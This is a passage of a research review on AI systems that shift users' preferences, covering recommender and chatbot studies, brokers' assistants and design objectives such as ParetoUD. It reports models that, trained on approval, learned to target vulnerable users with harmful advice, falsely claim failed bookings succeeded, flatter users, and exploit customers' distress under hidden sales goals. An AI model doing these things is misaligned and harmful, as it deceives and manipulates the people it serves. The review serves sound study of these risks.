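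The simulated users are also unusually passive. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), by contrast, users can click less in response to what the platform shows them, which can prevent their opinions from drifting and leaves the platform with less reward. The Q-learner had three sources to choose from and as many practice sessions as it needed, whereas a real platform has millions of items and noisy data. More useful simulations would vary the strength and duration of the effects, using estimates from experiments on people, and report the point at which systems begin to tamper with users' preferences.

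### What a test on a real platform would need

Researchers would need the platform's own logs, not just the data that users can download about themselves. The logs would have to include everything the platform showed each person, even items they ignored, and the probability with which it chose each one. Carroll and colleagues' method also works best with logs from many different recommenders. Even complete logs would not reflect taste alone, because people also use their clicks to influence later recommendations. In the experiment reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), 41% of people with an incentive to shape their later recommendations gave five likes or fewer, compared with 52% of the control group.

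Researchers would also need random assignment, which is possible when a platform cooperates, as in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. A short-video service promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed, and showed them to a random group of users between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 15%, and overall use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Detailed logs let the researchers see that the recommender had changed what it showed these users, and they concluded that it had detected an existing interest in celebrities. To check whether tastes had also changed, the platform could have shown both groups the same randomly chosen videos for a week afterward. Any remaining difference in what they watched would have come from the users rather than the feed.

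To test whether a system had learned to change people because doing so earned the platform more, the platform could train a myopic copy and a long-horizon copy of its recommender and randomly assign users to them. A third group would get a random feed. After some months, all three groups would see the same videos and answer questions about their interests outside the app. If the long-horizon group's tastes had shifted the most, and toward those that earn the platform more, tampering would be a serious possibility. The researchers would then run Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison by retraining the long-horizon copy on simulated users who are fitted to the platform's data but whose tastes it can't influence.

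That last step requires the training code and the exact reward, which companies guard more closely than user data. Researchers would also need to know how the company chooses between versions of its system and how long it tests them, because this selection process, Krueger and colleagues' outer loop, could bring back an incentive that the code appears to exclude. For a broker, the equivalent records would be every prompt it sent or considered sending, the rule or model used to choose the recipients, and the results of past A/B tests.

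## Language models trained to please, and their effect on people

A chatbot trained on its users' approval resembles a trading app tuned to increase trades, because in both cases the reward comes from the person the system influences. ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button after a reply, and OpenAI can train the chatbot on those ratings. The chatbot can get a thumbs-up by giving good advice, but also by flattering the user, hiding a mistake from her, or changing her idea of what good advice is.

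Chatbots run on language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Companies then adjust the models with reinforcement learning. Automated checks, paid raters or users score a model's replies, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses, but users often reveal a good deal about themselves before they rate anything.

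### Learning whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to earn thumbs-up from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained the model to give more of the kinds of reply that had been rated well. They chose four settings in which a responsible reply could get less approval.

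| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist that she wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for her wish | Encourage her, sometimes with practical tips |
| A user asks for a flight booking, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk her out of the trip |
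| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Her enjoyment after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks so that she is more likely to try it |
| A user asks a political question that reveals her views | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Llama had already been through safety training and behaved well in most conversations at the start, but the harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large, developed the same problems.

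In real life, many people would give a thumbs-down to a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore designed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded good advice and only a small share were "gameable", meaning that harmful advice could win their approval. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their backgrounds and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Gameable users' backgrounds hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without those hints.

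Such a small group matters because a model can raise its overall approval by treating that group differently. Suppose responsible advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of gameable ones, while encouragement gets one from 5% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone responsible advice wins approval 78.8% of the time, and encouraging everyone wins it only 6.7% of the time. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving everyone else responsible advice wins it 80.2% of the time. The company would see approval rise by 1.4 percentage points and could easily mistake this for an ordinary improvement.

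However, most of this isn't user tampering. In the therapy and political settings, the conversation ended after one reply, so changing what a user would want later could not raise the model's ratings. The model learned to identify users who would already approve of a harmful reply. The setting with the undecided user comes closer to tampering, because the model's first reply affected what she did, and her enjoyment then raised her later ratings. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which left more time for changes in a user to raise later ratings, but training became unstable and the models were not significantly more harmful.

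As with the simulated news readers in earlier studies, the researchers wrote the rule that rewards bad behavior, but they didn't write the targeting. Targeting needs only a few real users who approve of things that harm them. Such users probably exist, but it is less clear how well a model could identify them from the messy things real people write.

### Fixes that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This barely reduced the harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the fix was working.

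They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and started asking users whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but training on the remaining borderline ones still made the model consistently harmful.

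The trained models often showed few problems on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When only 2% of users had been gameable, they scored no differently from the original model. The tests measure average behavior, and these models behaved normally with almost everyone.

When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence about whether the model was deliberately manipulating anyone, because written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reaches its answer.

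### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

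The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI said that user feedback can favor agreeable replies, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the ratings signal, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

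The problem didn't show up in the A/B test, where the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of outer loop, in which a selection process can favor behavior that nobody asked for.

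In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to change its users in ways that raise its score, and people whose standards have shifted may report being perfectly satisfied.

The GPT-4o case is good evidence that training a chatbot partly on user approval can make it sycophantic without anyone intending it. It provides almost no evidence about lasting effects on people, because OpenAI's accounts include no measurements of what users chose or wanted afterward and the update was fully in place for only a few days.

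### Does a model aim for approval?

A model can learn to flatter because flattery was rewarded, without representing approval at all. It can also learn to work out what its scorer wants and provide it. The difference matters because a model that tracks its scorer could find ways to please that its training never rewarded.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping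 a promise and breaking it to finish a coding task.

Late in training, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the corresponding rates were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the later version's behavior in this task depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded. The same tendency appeared with trivial coding style choices, where the researchers set the grader's preferences against users' preferences, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

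The experiment used software as the grader and involved no attempt to influence a person. If the score came from users' ratings, a model with this tendency might work out what wins each user's approval and provide that. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but Højmark and colleagues didn't test it. User tampering, as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, also doesn't require a model to have such an aim.

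### Advisers with a hidden objective

Researchers usually study how language models affect people by telling a model to manipulate them. Such experiments show how much influence a model can have, but not that training would have led the model to use it.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people discussed invented dilemmas with an AI adviser. Some chose a product to buy, and others decided how to handle an emotional problem such as a conflict. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, and people rated the options before and after talking to the adviser. One version of the adviser tried to help, another had a hidden objective to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same objective plus a list of psychological tactics.

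In the emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases after talking to either manipulative adviser, compared with 13% after talking to the helpful one. In the financial dilemmas, they switched in about 60% of cases after talking to either manipulative adviser. The first version of the paper gives two different figures for the helpful adviser, 28% and 36%, so the size of the financial gap is uncertain, but both figures are below 60%.

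*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a later analysis in which the hidden objective raised the odds of favoring the inferior option five- to eightfold. The share of people favoring it rises by a smaller factor. If 20% would have favored that option anyway (odds of one to four), the increase brings the share to between 56% and 67%.

Giving the manipulative adviser a list of tactics made little difference to people's decisions, so a business could build such an adviser without expertise in psychology. Most people rated the manipulative advisers as helpful. In the financial dilemmas, 13% of people who used the manipulative adviser without the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 29% of those who used the one with the list.

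The new ratings probably reflect changes in belief rather than changes in preference in the stricter sense, though Sabour and colleagues describe them as shifts in preference. Someone who rates a useless product higher after an adviser praises it may want the same things as before but have a worse idea of how to get them. The comparison with the helpful adviser also exaggerates the harm relative to having no adviser, because the helpful adviser moved many people toward the best option.

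### How often a model manipulates and how well

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran a much larger test at Google DeepMind. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to discuss public policy, health or finance with Gemini 3 Pro. They secretly instructed the model to argue for one side in every conversation. They also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with some participants, and told it not to deceive others. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

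In the finance task, people divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. The model promoted one of the two. Afterward, participants could keep a small real bonus or stake it on their chosen strategy, supposedly with a chance to double it or lose half. Compared with the cards, both versions of the model made people more likely to switch to the promoted fund and to stake the bonus. The model was more effective in finance than in the other two topics.

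The researchers had asked people at the start which split would make the most profit over five years. Someone who changes their answer has mainly changed what they expect from the funds, and their taste for risk may not have changed. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that a conversation may have helped people understand the technical details better than the cards did. If so, part of the effect was ordinary learning from a biased source.

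In the policy conversations, the only ones the researchers checked for manipulative tactics, 30.3% of replies contained one when the model was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Yet the model was about equally good at changing people's minds and getting them to act with or without the instructions. In the finance task, the instructions made it better only at strengthening views that people already held.

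People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the world around them. These correlations are weak, and the model may have used guilt mostly on people who were already resisting. Still, training a chatbot to avoid guilt trips might make it more pleasant but no less effective at steering people.

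### Using a customer's troubles against her

An airline customer asks a chatbot whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and says money is extremely tight. Without further instructions, the chatbot recommends the refund every time. When the airline tells it to promote the voucher, it cites the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

Jiang and colleagues found this example in a test of 15 language models on 540 everyday decisions. For each decision, they recorded which of two options a model recommended by itself, then gave it a hidden business goal of promoting the other. With a plain instruction, the nine open models promoted the worse option in 54% of replies, up from 14% without the instruction. The share rose to 69% when the instruction offered points for success and told the model to consider the customer's beliefs, wants and fears.

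Each message from a vulnerable customer was paired with one that said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. The hidden goal made the open models use customers' situations to influence them more often in both cases, but the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers who were short of money than for those who were not. It was 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. Surprisingly, customers who admitted that they didn't understand the subject were safer than those who said they did.

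The plain instruction contained nothing about exploiting anyone, so the companies' systems would need only an ordinary sales goal to treat some customers this way. This resembles the targeting in Williams and colleagues' simulations, but nothing in Jiang and colleagues' test rewarded the models for it. The behavior must have come from the models' earlier training, and the study doesn't show which part.

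Of the 15 models, 14 followed the hidden goal, and 12 used a customer's distress or shortage of money to support it. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. This shows that models need not follow a business's instructions by default. The customers were scripted, so the study didn't measure whether these replies would persuade real people.

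The paper did measure whether an outsider could detect exploitative replies. Software trained on the replies distinguished exploitative from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy, without access to the hidden instructions. It was less accurate on kinds of vulnerability that weren't in its training data. Identifying whether a sales push came from the business or from the model itself was harder still when the business had told the model to hide its goal. Regulators could use such software to search complaint transcripts for suspicious replies, but they would still need the business's instructions to prove where a reply came from.

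### A fund that is worse in every market

The closest experiment to a broker's situation comes from three economists at the University of Bayreuth. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two providers of the same index fund. One charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the final value. A saver who pays in *x* each period ends up with

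(*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*) × the growth of the index,

where *β* is the fee for each purchase and *α* is the share taken at the end. The growth of the index is the same for both, so one provider is better whatever the market does.

Which of two providers is cheaper can depend on how much someone pays in each time, and hardly anyone would see this at a glance. Suppose provider A charges $1 per purchase and 4% at the end, while provider B charges $3 and 1%. After these fees, each $100 payment leaves $95.04 through A and $96.03 through B, so B is better. Each $50 payment leaves $47.04 through A and $46.53 through B, so A is better.

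Without advice, about 64% of people chose the better provider, according to the University of Bayreuth (2026). The share rose to about 87% when a chatbot promoted the better provider and fell to about 34% when it promoted the worse one. Participants earned more for choosing well, so they had a reason to resist bad advice.

This design separates choices from preferences unusually well. No taste for risk can justify picking a provider that pays less in every possible market. People who picked one must have misunderstood the fees or trusted the chatbot too much, and a correct calculation should have changed their minds. The chatbot shifted choices by about 30 percentage points, and it could do so without changing what people wanted.

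Some participants learned that the chatbot came from their bank, which had a financial interest in their decision, but this made no detectable difference. That result supports the idea behind the SEC's abandoned proposal, that disclosing a conflict of interest isn't enough. Human advisers who earned a commission also led people to the worse provider, but the effect was 13.6 percentage points smaller than with the bank's chatbot.

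More specific warnings might work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that marked manipulative phrases as they appeared and explained what each one might be for. Their beliefs moved 78% less toward the chatbot's objective. But every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so we can't tell whether the warnings would also put people off good advice. A broker that wanted to hide its chatbot's objective would also have little reason to add them.

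### Did anyone's preferences change?

These experiments measured people's answers and choices during or right after a conversation, so they couldn't test whether the changes lasted. The chatbot experiment by Rahman and colleagues measured values more directly, and the average shift had nearly disappeared one task later.

In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) report effects after a week in a study of 120 people. They calculated persistence with a model from epidemiology. Their index of lasting manipulation was 0.61 for the most affected group, but it was also 0.32 for people who had seen neutral replies. Such a high value without manipulation makes the index hard to interpret, so this result is weak evidence.

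Lasting change seems more likely among users of companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, because the relationship can continue for months. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 75-year-old man in China whose attachment to an AI companion almost ended his marriage. This case shows that strong attachment can happen, but not how common it is or whether the man was already lonely. Heavy use is a poor measure of dependence for the same reason that heavy trading is a poor measure of an acquired taste for trading. Researchers would need to randomly vary how the companion behaves, then make it behave the same way for everyone and check whether people still seek its company at the expense of other people's.

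Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Most objected to the manipulation they noticed, but a few accepted or even preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Some people may therefore have a meta-preference for a chatbot that flatters them. But these participants may also have liked the reply without considering how a year of such replies would affect them.

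### From chatbots to brokers

In a 2026 survey of 836 British retail investors cited by Greubel and colleagues, 54% had used AI to get information about investments, and 43% said they would use it to decide where to invest. Financial firms also have their own assistants, such as Bank of America's Erica, which had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025. Erica gives predefined answers, so it can't make up new arguments to suit a customer.

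A broker whose assistant runs on a language model could steer customers by adding one sentence to the assistant's instructions, such as a request to mention options trading more often. The experiments with hidden objectives suggest that this could change what many customers choose, and that a notice disclosing the broker's interest would do little to protect them. Some brokers now allow AI trading agents, and a customer using one might not see the advice before the trade happens.

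The assistant could also learn to steer customers without such an instruction. A broker might train it on thumbs-up ratings, or on whether customers trade after talking to it. Even without training it, a broker could test twenty versions of its instructions and keep the one that leads to the most trades. Jiang and colleagues found that the wording of an instruction greatly affected how often models pushed a goal, so the versions would differ in how often they led the assistant to encourage trading. The version the broker keeps might play on the worries of anxious customers, and its staff might never find out.

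No single study connects the two kinds of evidence. Williams and colleagues' models learned to manipulate through training, but their users were simulated. The advice experiments tested real people, using models that had been told what to promote. The nearest exception is a study by Wen and colleagues, described by Williams and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real raters into accepting wrong answers to factual and coding questions. The models learned to change what people believed because training rewarded it.

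A comparable study of investing could randomly assign consenting customers to an assistant trained on their approval, an assistant trained on the accuracy of its advice, or no assistant. After some months, the researchers would remove the assistants and use the tests from the proposed trading-app experiment to see whether any extra risk-taking outlasted the advice.

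## Which preferences a system should serve, and how it could be built to do so

Suppose an experiment like this did find a lasting change. A cautious saver, who used to put her spare money into an index fund and leave it there, has spent two years on a trading app. She now trades every day and enjoys it, even after moving to a broker with no alerts or lists. She accepts riskier lotteries than she once did, and learning her actual returns makes no difference. She approves of the change and thinks she used to be timid. Two years ago, the thought of ending up like this would have dismayed her.

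By the three tests, the app has changed her preferences. Its designers can't use more measurement to decide whether to serve her earlier preference for saving or her current preference for trading, because that depends on which of them ought to count.

### A model with changing reward functions

Most methods for aligning AI systems with people assume that each person has one fixed set of preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its model extends the Markov decision process by giving the person a "cognitive state", written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges a system's actions. The reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ) is the score she would give, while in state θ, to an action *a* that turns situation *s* into *s*′. The system's actions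 influence her next cognitive state.

A person in one cognitive state can also judge what happens to her in another. The saver has a view about how the app should treat her if she becomes a trader, and the trader has a view about how it should have treated her as a saver. A policy is optimal for a given cognitive state θ if no other policy earns a higher total reward under θ's reward function. The situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every cognitive state she could reach.

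In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a recommender can show a user named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If the recommender does nothing, he returns to his original views by the next step.

| Who is judging | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
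| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob never wants to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

### Serving present wants or initial wants

A designer might tell the system to add up the scores Bob gives at each step. Doing nothing for *H* steps then scores 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step, when he still has his original views, and 100 at every later step. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, by 20 to 0. Over three, showing him conspiracy theories scores higher, by 100 to 30, and its lead grows with each additional step. Bob's original objection counts only once because his views have changed by the second step.

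Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks come close to this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

Adding the original Bob's scores to the converted Bob's makes sense only if the two selves use a common scale, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish one. Someone could argue that the original Bob understated his objection and would have reported −1,000 if he had known what was at stake. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the original Bob could report an even stronger objection.

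If the designer uses only the scores of Bob's initial self, a system he starts using before his conversion leaves him alone. One he starts using afterward keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and would convert him again if he ever drifted back to his old views. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". An app that had learned the saver's wishes two years ago would always treat her new hobby as a mistake, while one she installed today would keep steering her back to trading even after she tired of it. Asking her again from time to time might not help, because someone a system has kept in one state may well ask to stay in it.

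We can't decide from the scores alone which self's preferences a system should serve. Carroll and colleagues give exactly the same scores to Bob's case and to Diana's, in which an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise when she is tired. Diana doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but she is glad of them once she has energy. Many people would approve of the trainer's nudges and object to Bob's conversion, yet any formula that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike. To decide whether the saver is more like Bob or Diana, we need information the scores don't include, such as what trading does to her life and how the app got her to like it.

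### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could choose. The table's last column shows how each would affect the saver if she and her trading self scored the app's prompts the way Bob's two selves score conspiracy theories.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main failure | What happens to the saver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people into someone easier to please | Converted |
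| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection | Converted |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early wants and can make the later self miserable | Left alone, but a system that starts with the trader keeps her trading |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that path | Left alone |
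| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Often permits little beyond inaction | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the current step only | Can still influence people, and makes the system less capable | Left alone, but a trader keeps trading |
| Privileged reward | Those of one self that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that self | Depends on the choice |
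| ParetoUD | Those of every self she could become | Often permits only inaction | Left alone |

Final reward permits even more influence than real-time reward. The system gains from converting Bob within a single step, because the converted Bob scores the conversion at 100, while the original Bob scores inaction at only 10. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

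ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows a policy only if every self the person could become likes it at least as well as having the system do nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This permits influence that all of the person's possible selves would welcome, but a single self who strongly objects is enough to rule a policy out. Kanwal and Tran complain that the rule would often lead to inaction in practice.

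That complaint matters less for a broker's alerts than for tutors or therapy chatbots, which are useful largely because they change people. If a broker sends no alerts, the trader can still open the app and buy whatever she likes. The harder problem is deciding what "doing nothing" means. It could mean sending no alerts, sending everyone the standard 5% alert, or having no app at all, and a policy could pass under one definition and fail under another.

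### Parfit's poet and Pettigrew's average

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the underlying problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined that when he was young, he wanted above all else to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later. Now he is older and the desire has gone, though he hasn't decided that poetry is worth any less. Parfit asked whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now.

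Most people would probably say no. If they are right, it is hard to claim that all of a person's desires count equally, whenever she has them. Parfit used cases like this to argue against the view that reasons for action must be neutral between different times in a life.

His point about conditions helps with the saver. If she avoided trading only because it bored her, her old preference gives her no reason to avoid it now that it doesn't. But if she wanted to be careful with money however she later felt, perhaps because she had watched a parent lose everything, her old preference was meant to cover exactly this situation.

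Carroll and colleagues adapt the poet example to show a risk of optimizing for initial reward. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and scores each further step at −10. A system that optimized for his original ambition would still push him into poetry and keep him there. A system that serves someone's initial preferences can therefore change those preferences and then ignore the new ones.

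In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should make decisions using a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value, which avoids having to choose between them. With Bob's scores and equal weights for the saver and the trader, a week of prompts scores 0 and a week without them scores −45. On this view, the app should send the prompts unless the saver gets more than about 65% of the weight.

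This result comes from the trader's strong dislike of being left alone, so it depends on the scores and weights, and we again have to find a common scale. Averaging also works better for a person making her own decision than for a company making it for her. If each year of her life counts equally, an app that turns her into a trader at 25 gives the trader most of the weight. The weights would have to exclude selves that the company created for its own benefit, so we still need an account of which changes are legitimate.

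### What would make the change legitimate?

One view is that we should respect what people choose. Tierney sets out the case for this view in *Gamification and securities regulation*, a 2021 draft. Trading that looks excessive to an economist may not seem excessive to the trader, who may be paying for entertainment, risk or the company of like-minded people online. He cites a study of clients at a German discount broker that identified recreation, sensation seeking and hopes of getting rich as plausible motives for trading.

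On this view, the trader's hobby is her own business, which is a good reason not to stop her from trading. But it gives the app little justification for turning the next saver into a trader, because everyone it successfully converts would pass the same test. Anyone who holds this view also has to explain why many people keep trading at a loss. Tierney reports that losing traders are more likely than others to quit, but that as a group they keep trading.

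Tierney himself argues that regulators should treat traders who prefer risk differently from traders whose preferences were distorted by design. He notes that securities law has traditionally focused on people who are misled, and has generally left people free to speculate for fun. The distinction works well for someone who was already a gambler, and for someone who taps "buy" because of a misleading screen. But the saver fits both descriptions, because she really does prefer risk now and the app's design caused that preference.

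Tierney acknowledges that it can be hard to tell what people would otherwise have chosen, since their trading preferences depend partly on the setting. A randomized comparison with a plain app could show how much the design changed people on average, but not whether the change was a distortion, since an app might also give people a lasting taste for diversification. Tierney also cites the legal scholar Michael Guttentag's point that exploitation doesn't require a deal the customer would have refused. Even if a trader's love of trading is entirely her own, a broker could use design to move her into products that leave the broker with more of the gains.

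Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, would ask what a user thinks of her own tastes. If she enjoys trading but wishes she didn't, they call it a "guilty pleasure". If she is happy to enjoy it, they call it a "righteous pleasure". They distinguish these attitudes from preferences about the future. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that helped him do so would benefit him. People can also care about how their tastes change. They may welcome a taste they acquired by learning but resent the same taste if someone engineered it.

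The trader now enjoys trading and approves of enjoying it. Two years ago, when she was a saver, she had no wish to acquire the taste, so the app wronged her by the meta-preferences she held then. Ashton and Franklin propose that a system ask for consent before changing a person's preferences, much as film ratings warn people about what they are going to see. They admit that a system could get around this by changing the person's meta-preferences first. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but leave open how easily a system could shift them.

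Kanwal and Tran would accept influence within limits. One of their conditions, reflective endorsement, is that a person looking back from the end of the period does not regret how things went. The trader easily meets this condition. It helps catch changes that people come to regret, but it doesn't protect against a change so thorough that the person doesn't regret it.

Their budget for total influence is stricter, because it compares her preferences with those she would have developed under a baseline policy. Suppose her taste for trading, rated from 0 to 1, would have stayed at 0.1 on a plain app. If the alerts hold it at 0.7 for 50 weeks, the weekly gaps of 0.6 add up to 30. Under a budget of 10, the alerts could hold it no higher than 0.3 for that long. The saver's conversion would therefore probably fail this test, even if she now approves of it.

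However, the budget limits only the shift in a customer's expected preferences. An alert policy with a 3% chance of moving her taste from 0.1 to 1 shifts her expected taste by only 0.027, so it could stay within a tight budget while moving three customers in every hundred all the way to 1. A broker that adopted this rule should also limit how many customers' preferences it changes by a large amount.

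Kanwal and Tran add three conditions: a system shouldn't worsen factual errors that shape what someone wants, shouldn't set her urges against her deeper commitments, and should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. These conditions would rule out an app that made trading enjoyable by convincing her she was good at it, or that left her trading with money she still wanted for retirement. They would still allow an app to convert a well-informed woman to trading as a hobby she can afford. Kanwal and Tran say that other conditions could also be reasonable, and that a baseline without intervention is a bad guide when someone's path is already harmful, as with addiction.

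Much of the disagreement comes from conflating whether the app should let the trader trade today with whether it was entitled to change her preferences. Her approval is a strong reason to let her trade, but weak evidence that the app was entitled to change her, because the change itself may have produced the approval. What she would have agreed to beforehand, as a saver with accurate information, seems a much better guide to the second question. A broker can largely respect both her earlier and current preferences by letting her trade without prompting her to. She has lost little if she keeps trading, and if her interest fades once the prompts stop, her new preference was less firm than it looked.

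### Shortening the horizon

A broker could reward its alert system only for trades that customers place within a day of each alert. The system would then gain nothing from an alert that annoys a customer today but makes her keener to trade next month. But a system with this short horizon can still change people as a by-product, and a company that keeps whichever version earned the most over six months can restore the incentive to make customers keener over time.

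A system with a short horizon can also miss delayed harms. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less. A recommender that looks one step ahead shows clickbait to anyone who still trusts it, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A broker's system with a one-day horizon counts an alert that sets off a panicked sale as a success, even if the customer then turns off all notifications.

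There may be no safe planning horizon between short and long. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system earns 1 point per step by leaving a person alone. If it influences her, it loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. Influencing her earns more in total only if the system plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead. This could describe a broker whose new enthusiasts trade heavily for a while and then burn out. If they never burned out, a longer horizon would only strengthen the incentive to influence them. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with an irreversible change, that if the changed person yields a higher average reward in the long run, a system with a long enough horizon always does better by changing her, however many points it loses at first.

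### Planning as if tastes were out of reach

Path-specific objectives let a system plan ahead without rewarding it for changing people. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to manipulate. A person's tastes are an obvious candidate. The designers choose a default action, such as sending no alert, and estimate how the delicate part would develop after it. The system then scores each possible action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed that way.

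They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate, the agent computes its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, though, the agent takes the short way. It adapts to changes in the delicate part of the world without having a reason to cause them.

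In the earlier example of calm and excited customers, this removes the system's reason to excite anyone, because it calculates next week's trades as if a calm customer had stayed calm. But the system still prompts customers who became excited by market news, and the prompts keep them excited, so it behaves just like the myopic system.

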